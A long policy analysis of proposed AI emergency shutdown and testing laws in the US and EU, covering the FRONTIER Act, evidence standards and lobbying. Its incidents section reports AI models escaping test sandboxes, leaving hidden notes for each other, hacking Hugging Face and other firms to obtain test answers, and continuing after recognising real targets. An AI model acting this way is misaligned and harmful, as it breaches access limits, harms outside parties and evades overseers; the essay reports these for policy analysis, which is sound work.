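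Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. Days earlier, an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office.

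Under the House bill, the secretary could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. This power would mainly help contain a disaster and would rarely stop a first release. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes it as applying when a deployed model causes the harm. The system that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would define which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

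In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar came close to a bill and then stalled. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce one the following week. According to Stan, citing Reuters, the negotiators wanted to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests. At the end of the month, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

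On 19 November three House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which is separate from Warner's purchasing bill of the same name. The House proposal would create emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text.

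Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress before *Politico* published it on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts, according to *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) in Tech Times UK, which asked in its headline whether 50 people could be put at risk before the government could act.

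The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the American bills, uses almost the same number. Its threshold describes the size of the disaster officials fear, so they can act before anyone dies. The complaint that officials must wait for deaths applies better to the Kill Switch Act, under which ten people may already have died by the time officials can act.

| Proposal | Who decides | What must be shown | Duration | Appeal | Penalty |
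|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Congress, through a ban in the statute | The developer did not cooperate with testing | Until it cooperates | — | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
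| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A serious incident | — | — | Up to $20 million a day |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | The government; details unsettled | The model is unsafe | — | Federal court | — |
| House SAFE AI Act outline | — | Serious and immediate danger | — | — | Civil penalties |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | — | — | — |

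A dash marks a term that the announcements and press reports leave out.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July. It has three sponsors from each party and went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

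The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The risk is *imminent* if it is "present or impending".

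Under this wording, a risk can be imminent even if the disaster is years away. If a model could help a group build a pathogen in two years, the risk would exist as soon as the group could use the model. A developer would reply that "imminent" must exclude some risks. A court would decide the point for itself, because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The most relevant precedent, a pesticide case called *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), favours the government. The federal appeals court in Washington held that an "imminent hazard" need not be a crisis, and that a substantial likelihood of serious harm within a year or two was enough. The same court would hear appeals under section 8.

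The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" and no technical assessment. The secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger is too urgent to wait. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the secretary serves such an order on the developer whose model can break into an electricity company's control systems.

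| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for Commerce to decide, if the request came on 11 March |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final one. |
| 13 July | A final order issued on 14 April lapses unless the secretary renews it. |

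At the hearing, the secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a supplier suspected of fraud, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. In 1972, an appeals court compared that standard to the probable cause police need for an arrest. The secretary who issued the order also chooses the officer who hears the challenge, which further disadvantages the developer.

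A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. If Commerce has published relevant test methods, it must apply them. The secretary may renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. If Commerce fails to decide a hearing request in time, it cannot issue a final order, and the provisional one lapses on day 45, just as a hold ends under deemed approval when the government does not act. The secretary cannot then repeat the provisional order without materially different facts.

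Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that section 8 or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington may set aside the final order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The June order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this procedure it would probably have ended before any judge considered the evidence. If courts treated a release as speech, a wait of up to 45 days would also be hard to reconcile with *Freedman v. Maryland*, which requires a prompt decision by a judge.

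A developer that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill's threshold for a "very large" developer is $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would exceed the daily revenue of a company at that threshold. Much richer companies might be able to pay, and their executives would have more reason to fear prison than the fine.

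The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under a new name. The secretary can also order something narrower than a shutdown, such as removing one group of users or keeping the model offline until a named safeguard is in place.

Section 8 would also restrain the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI has argued for a federal statute partly because the June order gave Anthropic no due process. But a future secretary could avoid section 8 by giving a different reason for the limit. Lutnick's June letter mentioned foreign military intelligence, which officials could present as an ordinary export-control concern. The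 developer could sue to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason.

Some critics find the power too narrow. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that the bill would give officials a lot of information but let them act only on large events. If thieves copied a model's weights, for example, the developer would have to report it, but the secretary could not suspend the model unless the theft also created a catastrophic risk.

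The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by Trahan's office, describes the emergency power in the same terms as the July text. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow. The burden of proof and the 45-day limit could still change until Congress acts on a final text.

### The European Union's powers

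The European Union already has a general power to take a model off the market, although developers need no approval to release one. Its AI Act (2024) has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

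The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, is presumed to qualify. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary.

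Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses may face a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum rises with the size of the company, unlike the FRONTIER Act's, which is fixed.

The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation gives rise to a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no separate, higher standard for withdrawing a model. It requires only that measures be necessary and appropriate, although EU law also requires them to be proportionate. The danger need not be imminent, and the restriction has no fixed end date. A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, but must obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

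The Commission therefore has wider grounds for acting than the commerce secretary would have under section 8, but no clause requires a developer to wait while the Commission evaluates a new model.

### What a failed test shows

All these powers depend on evidence, and dangerous models may be rare enough to make a failed test misleading. Suppose 1% of frontier models are dangerous, and that 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones fail a test. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the true rates.

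Suppose that out of 1,000 models, ten are dangerous, and a test catches eight of them but also fails 99 of the 990 safe ones. Of the 107 models that fail, eight, or about 7.5%, are dangerous. With 30 new models a year, officials would see about three false alarms annually and catch a dangerous model about once every four years.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. The next table assumes that the tests have the same accuracy and independent errors.

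| Tests failed in a row | Chance that the model is dangerous | Dangerous models stopped, out of 10 | Safe models stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.5% | 8 | 99 |
| Two | 39% | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| Three | 84% | 5.1 | 1 |

American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. Some serious cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, which lawyers often put at around 75%. The evidence against a model would meet either standard only if the model failed all three tests, and a government that waited for three failures would miss almost half of the dangerous models. "Adequate evidence" is a lower standard. Courts refuse to put a number on probable cause, but if the secretary had to prove that the model was dangerous, two failures might be enough and one almost certainly would not be.

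The standard in the FRONTIER Act is easier to meet, because the secretary has to prove only a *risk*. Officials might establish beyond any doubt that a model has a 7.5% chance of being able to help kill thousands of people. People could still dispute whether 7.5% is "material", because the bill gives no figure. A legislature therefore has to decide how large a risk justifies stopping a release, as well as how strong the evidence of that risk must be.

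Assuming that the tests are independent also makes them look more informative than they are. Running the same virology quiz three times adds little, since a safe model that fails once because of some quirk will probably fail again. A laboratory trial or an expert's reading of the answers would add more. Some evidence is also much stronger than a test score. If testers watch the model take over a replica of the electricity company's control system, they hardly need statistics on how often models in general are dangerous.

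The share of models that are dangerous may rise as models improve. If it reached 10%, a model that failed the original test once would have a 47% chance of being dangerous.

### How sure officials should be

The right threshold for delaying a release depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *D* be the harm from delaying a safe model and *H* the harm that delaying a dangerous one would prevent. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, delay is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*).

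Suppose that suspending a safe model for 45 days would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, and that failing to suspend a dangerous one would allow $10 billion of harm. Suspension is then justified if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 4.8%, and a single failed test is enough to meet that threshold. If the harm were $1 billion, the threshold would be 33%, and officials should wait for a second failure. "More likely than not" is the right standard only when the two mistakes are equally costly.

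Longer orders need better evidence. A delay three times as long, at three times the cost, would raise the threshold in the $10 billion case from 4.8% to 13%. This supports the FRONTIER Act's basic design, which requires only a preliminary judgement for the first 45 days but a written finding for the next 90. It also supports partial orders, since removing one dangerous capability costs much less than shutting down the whole model.

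*H* is easy to exaggerate because most models that could help with an attack may never do so. Few people want to carry one out, and many of those who do are incompetent. If only one dangerous model in ten would lead to the $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the threshold is 33% again. The harm also shrinks if a rival model already offers the same help, which was Anthropic's argument about Fable 5. *D* is easy to underestimate because a delayed model might have found software flaws before criminals did.

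The calculation requires officials to put a price on lives. American agencies do this routinely, although Anthropic's critics find it offensive. The Transportation Department values preventing one death at about $13 million, so preventing 50 would be worth about $650 million, not far from the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion limit for property damage. A regulator that refused to choose a figure would still imply one whenever it allowed or stopped a release.

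### Licences or emergency orders

Unlike a licensing system, an emergency order lets the developer go ahead until officials object. Supporters of licensing argue that a catastrophe cannot be corrected afterwards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes treating AI as the government treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, with hazard levels and required safeguards that apply before anyone is hurt. It points out that the Pentagon checks how weapons are built without waiting for one to misfire.

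Officials may also be reluctant to use an emergency power. Since 1962 the US health secretary has been able to suspend approval of a drug at once if it poses an imminent hazard. A secretary appears to have done so only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. This is partly because drug companies usually withdraw a product when officials ask, so the threat of suspension is usually enough. But the drug regulator has also checked those products before they go on sale. An AI regulator with only emergency orders would rely on them much more.

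One objection to licensing is that nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe. A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model may pass only because the testers asked the wrong questions. Khan argues that the evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint depend on methods that do not yet exist. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says that testers still can't tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. A licensing agency that insisted on proof of safety might therefore approve nothing, while one under pressure might approve everything and give the public false confidence.

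Deciding who bears the burden of proof would settle little by itself. In the error example, a model that fails one test still has a 92.5% chance of being safe, so it would get its licence if the applicant had only to show that it was more likely safe than not. A useful licensing standard would have to be far stricter. A model that passes has about a one-in-450 chance of being dangerous, down from one in 100 before the test, and a legislature would have to decide whether that was low enough.

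For models that run on a developer's own servers, emergency orders seem better than licensing at present, because officials can still act after release and can base their case on one demonstrated danger. The argument for licensing is much stronger for models with downloadable weights, since an order issued even a day after release achieves almost nothing. Even for these models, a short hold that officials could extend would avoid requiring proof of safety that developers cannot yet provide.

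In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the Bureau of AI, a website about AI risk management, points out a practical weakness in recent American proposals for emergency orders, which assume that somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. It wants lawmakers to specify what evidence triggers a shutdown and to establish whether anyone has practised one. Commerce could partly meet this objection by publishing its test methods early, but section 8 requires it to follow them only if it has published them, so a secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any.

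### Officials or judges

Under American law, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out immediately, while an inspector in most other workplaces has to persuade the employer to act or ask a court for an order. Congress evidently thought that dangers in mines were too urgent to wait for a court, and supporters of letting an agency stop a release think the same of AI. A cyberattack can spread in minutes, and officials may be relying on intelligence that they can't easily show in open court.

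Courts can move quickly. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. Judges also handle classified evidence. Their main weakness is a lack of technical knowledge, so a judge facing a confident official and an alarming demonstration might approve almost any request.

A commerce secretary has access to experts but may ignore them. Under section 8, the secretary must consult the department's new under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. The secretary also works for a president who may have promised to beat China or may dislike the developer. A judge with life tenure has less reason to care about the president's promises or dislikes.

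Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have let a federal or state attorney general ask a court to block a model after a licensed private assessor found it too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner. In July they changed the order so that the secretary would decide first and the court would come last. Anthropic's draft would return the first decision to a court, and Cruz has asked for "independent judges".

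Congress could combine the two by letting the secretary suspend a model at once and requiring a judge's approval within 14 days. The judge could approve the suspension on adequate evidence of a material risk, but would have to find that such a risk more likely than not exists before issuing any longer order. Officials could still act immediately, and a developer with a good answer would wait at most two weeks for an independent decision instead of up to 45 days. The government would have to prepare its evidence sooner, which might be difficult for a biological danger that takes months to test. In such a case, the judge could extend only a narrow restriction, such as blocking virology questions, and let the developer release the model with that restriction in place.

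## Should access begin at training, internal use or public release?

Under most American proposals, officials would first see a model shortly before its public release, when its developer may already have been using it for months. Starting earlier would let officials see more of what happens inside AI companies, but they would also have to test models that are unfinished or will never be sold.

### From training to release

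Suppose the developer planning a 1 March 2027 release began training its model in August 2026, let its own engineers use it from 4 January 2027, and gave it to trusted partners on 1 February.

Training has two main stages. The model first learns to predict text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. A tester could examine a checkpoint to estimate roughly how capable the finished model would be and to look for bad habits, such as cheating on tasks. Harm is possible during training, because the model runs programs during reinforcement learning and thieves could copy any checkpoint. Halting training would leave thousands of expensive chips idle unless the developer had other work for them.

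By January, testers could measure most of the model's abilities. The developer's staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, often with access to company systems and fewer filters than customers will face. If it malfunctions, it could damage those systems or pass a flaw on to the next model. A delay at this stage would slow the developer's research.

In February the electricity company starts using the model to look for flaws in its control systems. Testers could then study how the model behaves with a customer's real tools, and a dishonest employee at a partner company could misuse it. But a delay at this stage would stop the electricity company from fixing those flaws. Testers can't try the finished product with all its safeguards until around 1 March. After that, anyone who gets past the safeguards can do harm, and a delay reduces the developer's sales and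 keeps a useful tool from its customers.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI started reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how copies of these models, working on separate tasks, began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. On 26 May, one of them used a flaw in the server to reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. The copies used the server so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests, for which it switches off some safeguards to measure a model's full ability.

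By 8 July the agents were online again. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own tests until 20 July.

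OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that an internal team had already noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test run could continue.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, and the company later found a fourth, from January. Each involved a different model: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an unfinished version of Opus 4.6, and a research model that Anthropic used only in-house. Anthropic had told each model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left a connection open in tests built by Irregular, an outside firm.

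Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 identified the company it had reached as real but continued. The research model stopped after identifying its target as real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular when a Meta model broke into an outside service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Democratic senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's "internal deployment safeguards" in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

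An incident also occurred during government testing. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the model had internet access by design.

### What a release check would have caught

A check at public release would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because they all happened during testing. It would never have covered OpenAI's main research model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first called this model "pre-release", but the company later described it as a prototype "not intended for release". A release check would have covered Anthropic's research model only if the company had decided to sell it.

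For the commercial models, a release check could at best have revealed the behaviour before customers got access, and even that is far from certain. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cyber test that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Government testers might have missed the problem for the same reason.

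The finished products might also have passed a fair test. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth, and OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The models were most dangerous inside the companies, where staff had deliberately removed those protections.

Giving officials the models sooner would not necessarily have helped either. If OpenAI had sent CAISI a checkpoint in May and CAISI had tested it on its own computers, the testers would not have seen the notes on OpenAI's server, though somebody with access to OpenAI's logs might have. The incidents are therefore better evidence for letting outsiders see records, staff and test environments than for delivering models earlier. The British incident shows that extra testing itself carries a risk, so any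 law that requires it should also set rules for containing the models.

Outsiders would also have had a chance to challenge the companies' explanations. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, after studying the transcripts more closely, it had concluded that the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning. It has since given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

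### Arguments for and against an early start

If access began at internal use, a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model to itself. Otherwise, a company could profit greatly from using that model to design better ones while officials tested only the weaker models it sold. Testers would also see models whose weights might be stolen, even if the developer never released them.

An early start can also shorten the delay to release. In the example, testers who received the model on 4 January would have 56 days before the planned launch, more than the 45 days in Warner's September bill. The developer could keep using the model during the tests and would have time to fix any problems the testers found.

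The strongest objection to early testing is that unfinished models change. A test result from October may no longer hold by March, because further training can add dangerous abilities or remove harmful behavior. Developers also add many safeguards late, so an early test can overstate the danger to the public. Officials would have to repeat their main tests on the final version, and with too few testers, each early test could lengthen the wait for models close to release.

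Early access is also more intrusive. Training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a single company can have several research models in training at once. Early access poses a legal problem too, because Congress cannot make testing a condition of sale for a model the developer never releases. It would have to rely more heavily on powers of inspection, which the Fourth Amendment restricts.

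One alternative is to place evaluators inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require frontier developers to admit "embedded evaluators" with roughly the same access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could notice problems, such as agents leaving notes for each other, without testing every checkpoint. But they would depend on the company's goodwill in their daily work, and might hesitate to report colleagues they had come to know.

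### How laws draw the line

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety policies. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving an outside firm access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. Several other rules apply their main duties at a similar point, then add a provision for internal use.

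| Rule | Event that triggers the main duties | What it requires before then |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Making the model available to a third party | A policy on extensive internal use, and regular summaries of its risks for the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | A policy covering internal use |
| EU AI Act | "Placing on the market" | Notice to the Commission once training passes the computing threshold |
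| S.5061 | Introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce | Access for the NSA at least 21 days earlier |
| FRONTIER Act | Making the model available to a third party | A policy on all internal use, regular risk summaries, and outside assessment of the largest developers |

Laws can differ in how much internal use triggers a review. SB 53 requires a developer to review the risks before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". OpenAI says only a few of its staff used the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so this review might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the word "extensively", so developers would review whether to use a model internally at all.

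The version of the RAISE Act that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 went further. Its definition of deploying a model included "to use a frontier model", with exceptions for training and evaluation. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The EU AI Act defines "placing on the market" as "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. It generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. According to its preamble, developers' duties should also not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes", provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that only writes research code, but the Commission could reply that the code is essential to the developer's next product.

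S.5061 is least clear about internal use. A model that never leaves the company has probably not been introduced into commerce, even if the company uses it to write software for sale.

The reports on internal use may also come too rarely. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, developers would normally send officials a risk summary every three months, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would have to report at least every six months. OpenAI began reinforcement learning on its research models in May and June and stopped using the main one on 25 July. A developer could therefore start and stop using a model between two reports.

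The FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents would work faster. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes "loss of control" of a model, after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If what OpenAI's team saw in late May met that test, OpenAI would have had to report it roughly six weeks before the break-in. But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the significance of the notes at the time. The state laws are narrower. They generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with an earlier draft of the federal bill.

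None of these rules gives a government tester routine access to a model that a developer uses only internally. Amodei's proposals would come closer by making testing mandatory and letting the government block both releases and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also restrict internal use, but officials would first have to find out about the danger.

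### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced an experiment at Anthropic. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic can still test the model and use it for safety research during those two weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full.

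The wait is meant as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend the wait.

During the wait, a warning from testers could still change how a developer used a model to build the next one. But fourteen days is less time than METR had with o3, and only enough for automated tests and a quick look at the results. Anthropic's wait also would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, which happened during the kind of cyber tests still allowed during the wait.

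Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the 14 days "non-negligible". Using a forecasting model, the AI Futures Project estimated that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, though the project stresses that its estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches dangerous levels, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

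### Why open weights need a final check

Even with good access during internal use, officials need a final check before a developer publishes a model's weights. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June and relaunch it with a better filter because it had kept the weights private. If it had published them on 9 June, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept running the model without the new filter.

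The tests also need to be different. People who have the weights can remove any outside filters and retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse. Testers should therefore try to do the same and judge the model by what it can do afterwards, because good behaviour in the developer's own app is weak evidence of what people with the weights could make it do.

A hosted model may need a second check if its developer later decides to publish the weights. The FRONTIER Act counts publishing weights as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report on the model's risks. But the developer may publish this report with the weights, which leaves officials no time to object before release.

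A false alarm is easier to correct. If testers wrongly delay an open model, the developer can publish it a month later, but researchers who wanted to study it and businesses that wanted to run it privately lose that month. The case for delay is weaker when people can already download an equally capable model. When they can't, the developer could first offer the model through its own servers for a couple of months. Users would find many of the flaws that testers had missed, and the developer could still withhold the weights.

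## Where do AI developers stand, and how have they changed since 2023?

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress to license frontier models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous", and OpenAI now supports mandatory testing without a government power to block releases. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests in 2023, argued mainly for disclosure in 2024 and 2025, and now wants the government to be able to stop a release. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have said much less about whether testing should be mandatory, though all of them accept some outside testing.

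### Licences and promises

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, also proposed licences for the most capable models that month, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went nearly as far in July, telling senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by government experts. But in comments to the Commerce Department that June, Google favoured leaving AI to existing regulators, with technical help from NIST, over creating a new agency.

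The companies' commitments were voluntary. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft promised the White House that people inside and outside each company would test its models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, those five and xAI promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. All six thus agreed that some models should not be released, but each company would decide which of its own models to withhold.

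### California's SB 1047

The first serious bill to test this support was SB 1047, which California lawmakers passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It would not have required government testing or approval, so it was much milder than the licensing Altman had requested.

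OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI's letter to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, argued that frontier AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one that would greatly narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made several of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

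Amodei described this lobbying in a long post in December 2026, which the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 summarises in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He recalled that the large companies hated the bill far more than they usually hate legislation, and that he expected a veto unless at least one of them stayed neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and phoned Newsom. He presents this work as evidence of commitment, and it probably did improve the bill's chances. But the letter also asked lawmakers to weaken the part of the bill that came closest to giving the government power over releases.

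In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published on 10 June 2026, Amodei writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless work and missed the main risks. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance effort. A company can change its own policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

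### 2025: relief from the states

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and asked for ideas for a national AI plan. In its March submission, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare companies from state AI laws. Google also asked for federal law to displace state rules on frontier models. Meta defended models with downloadable weights. Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test models for national-security dangers, but did not ask for it to have the power to block them. Altman made his "disastrous" remark at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May.

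In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* and asked for a federal transparency standard. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. That summer Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

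AI companies and their leaders also spent money on elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

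One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Yet in June 2026 OpenAI named the RAISE Act, along with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, as the foundation for a federal law. The company can fairly say that it does not control its president's donations, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a stricter bill would have noticed them.

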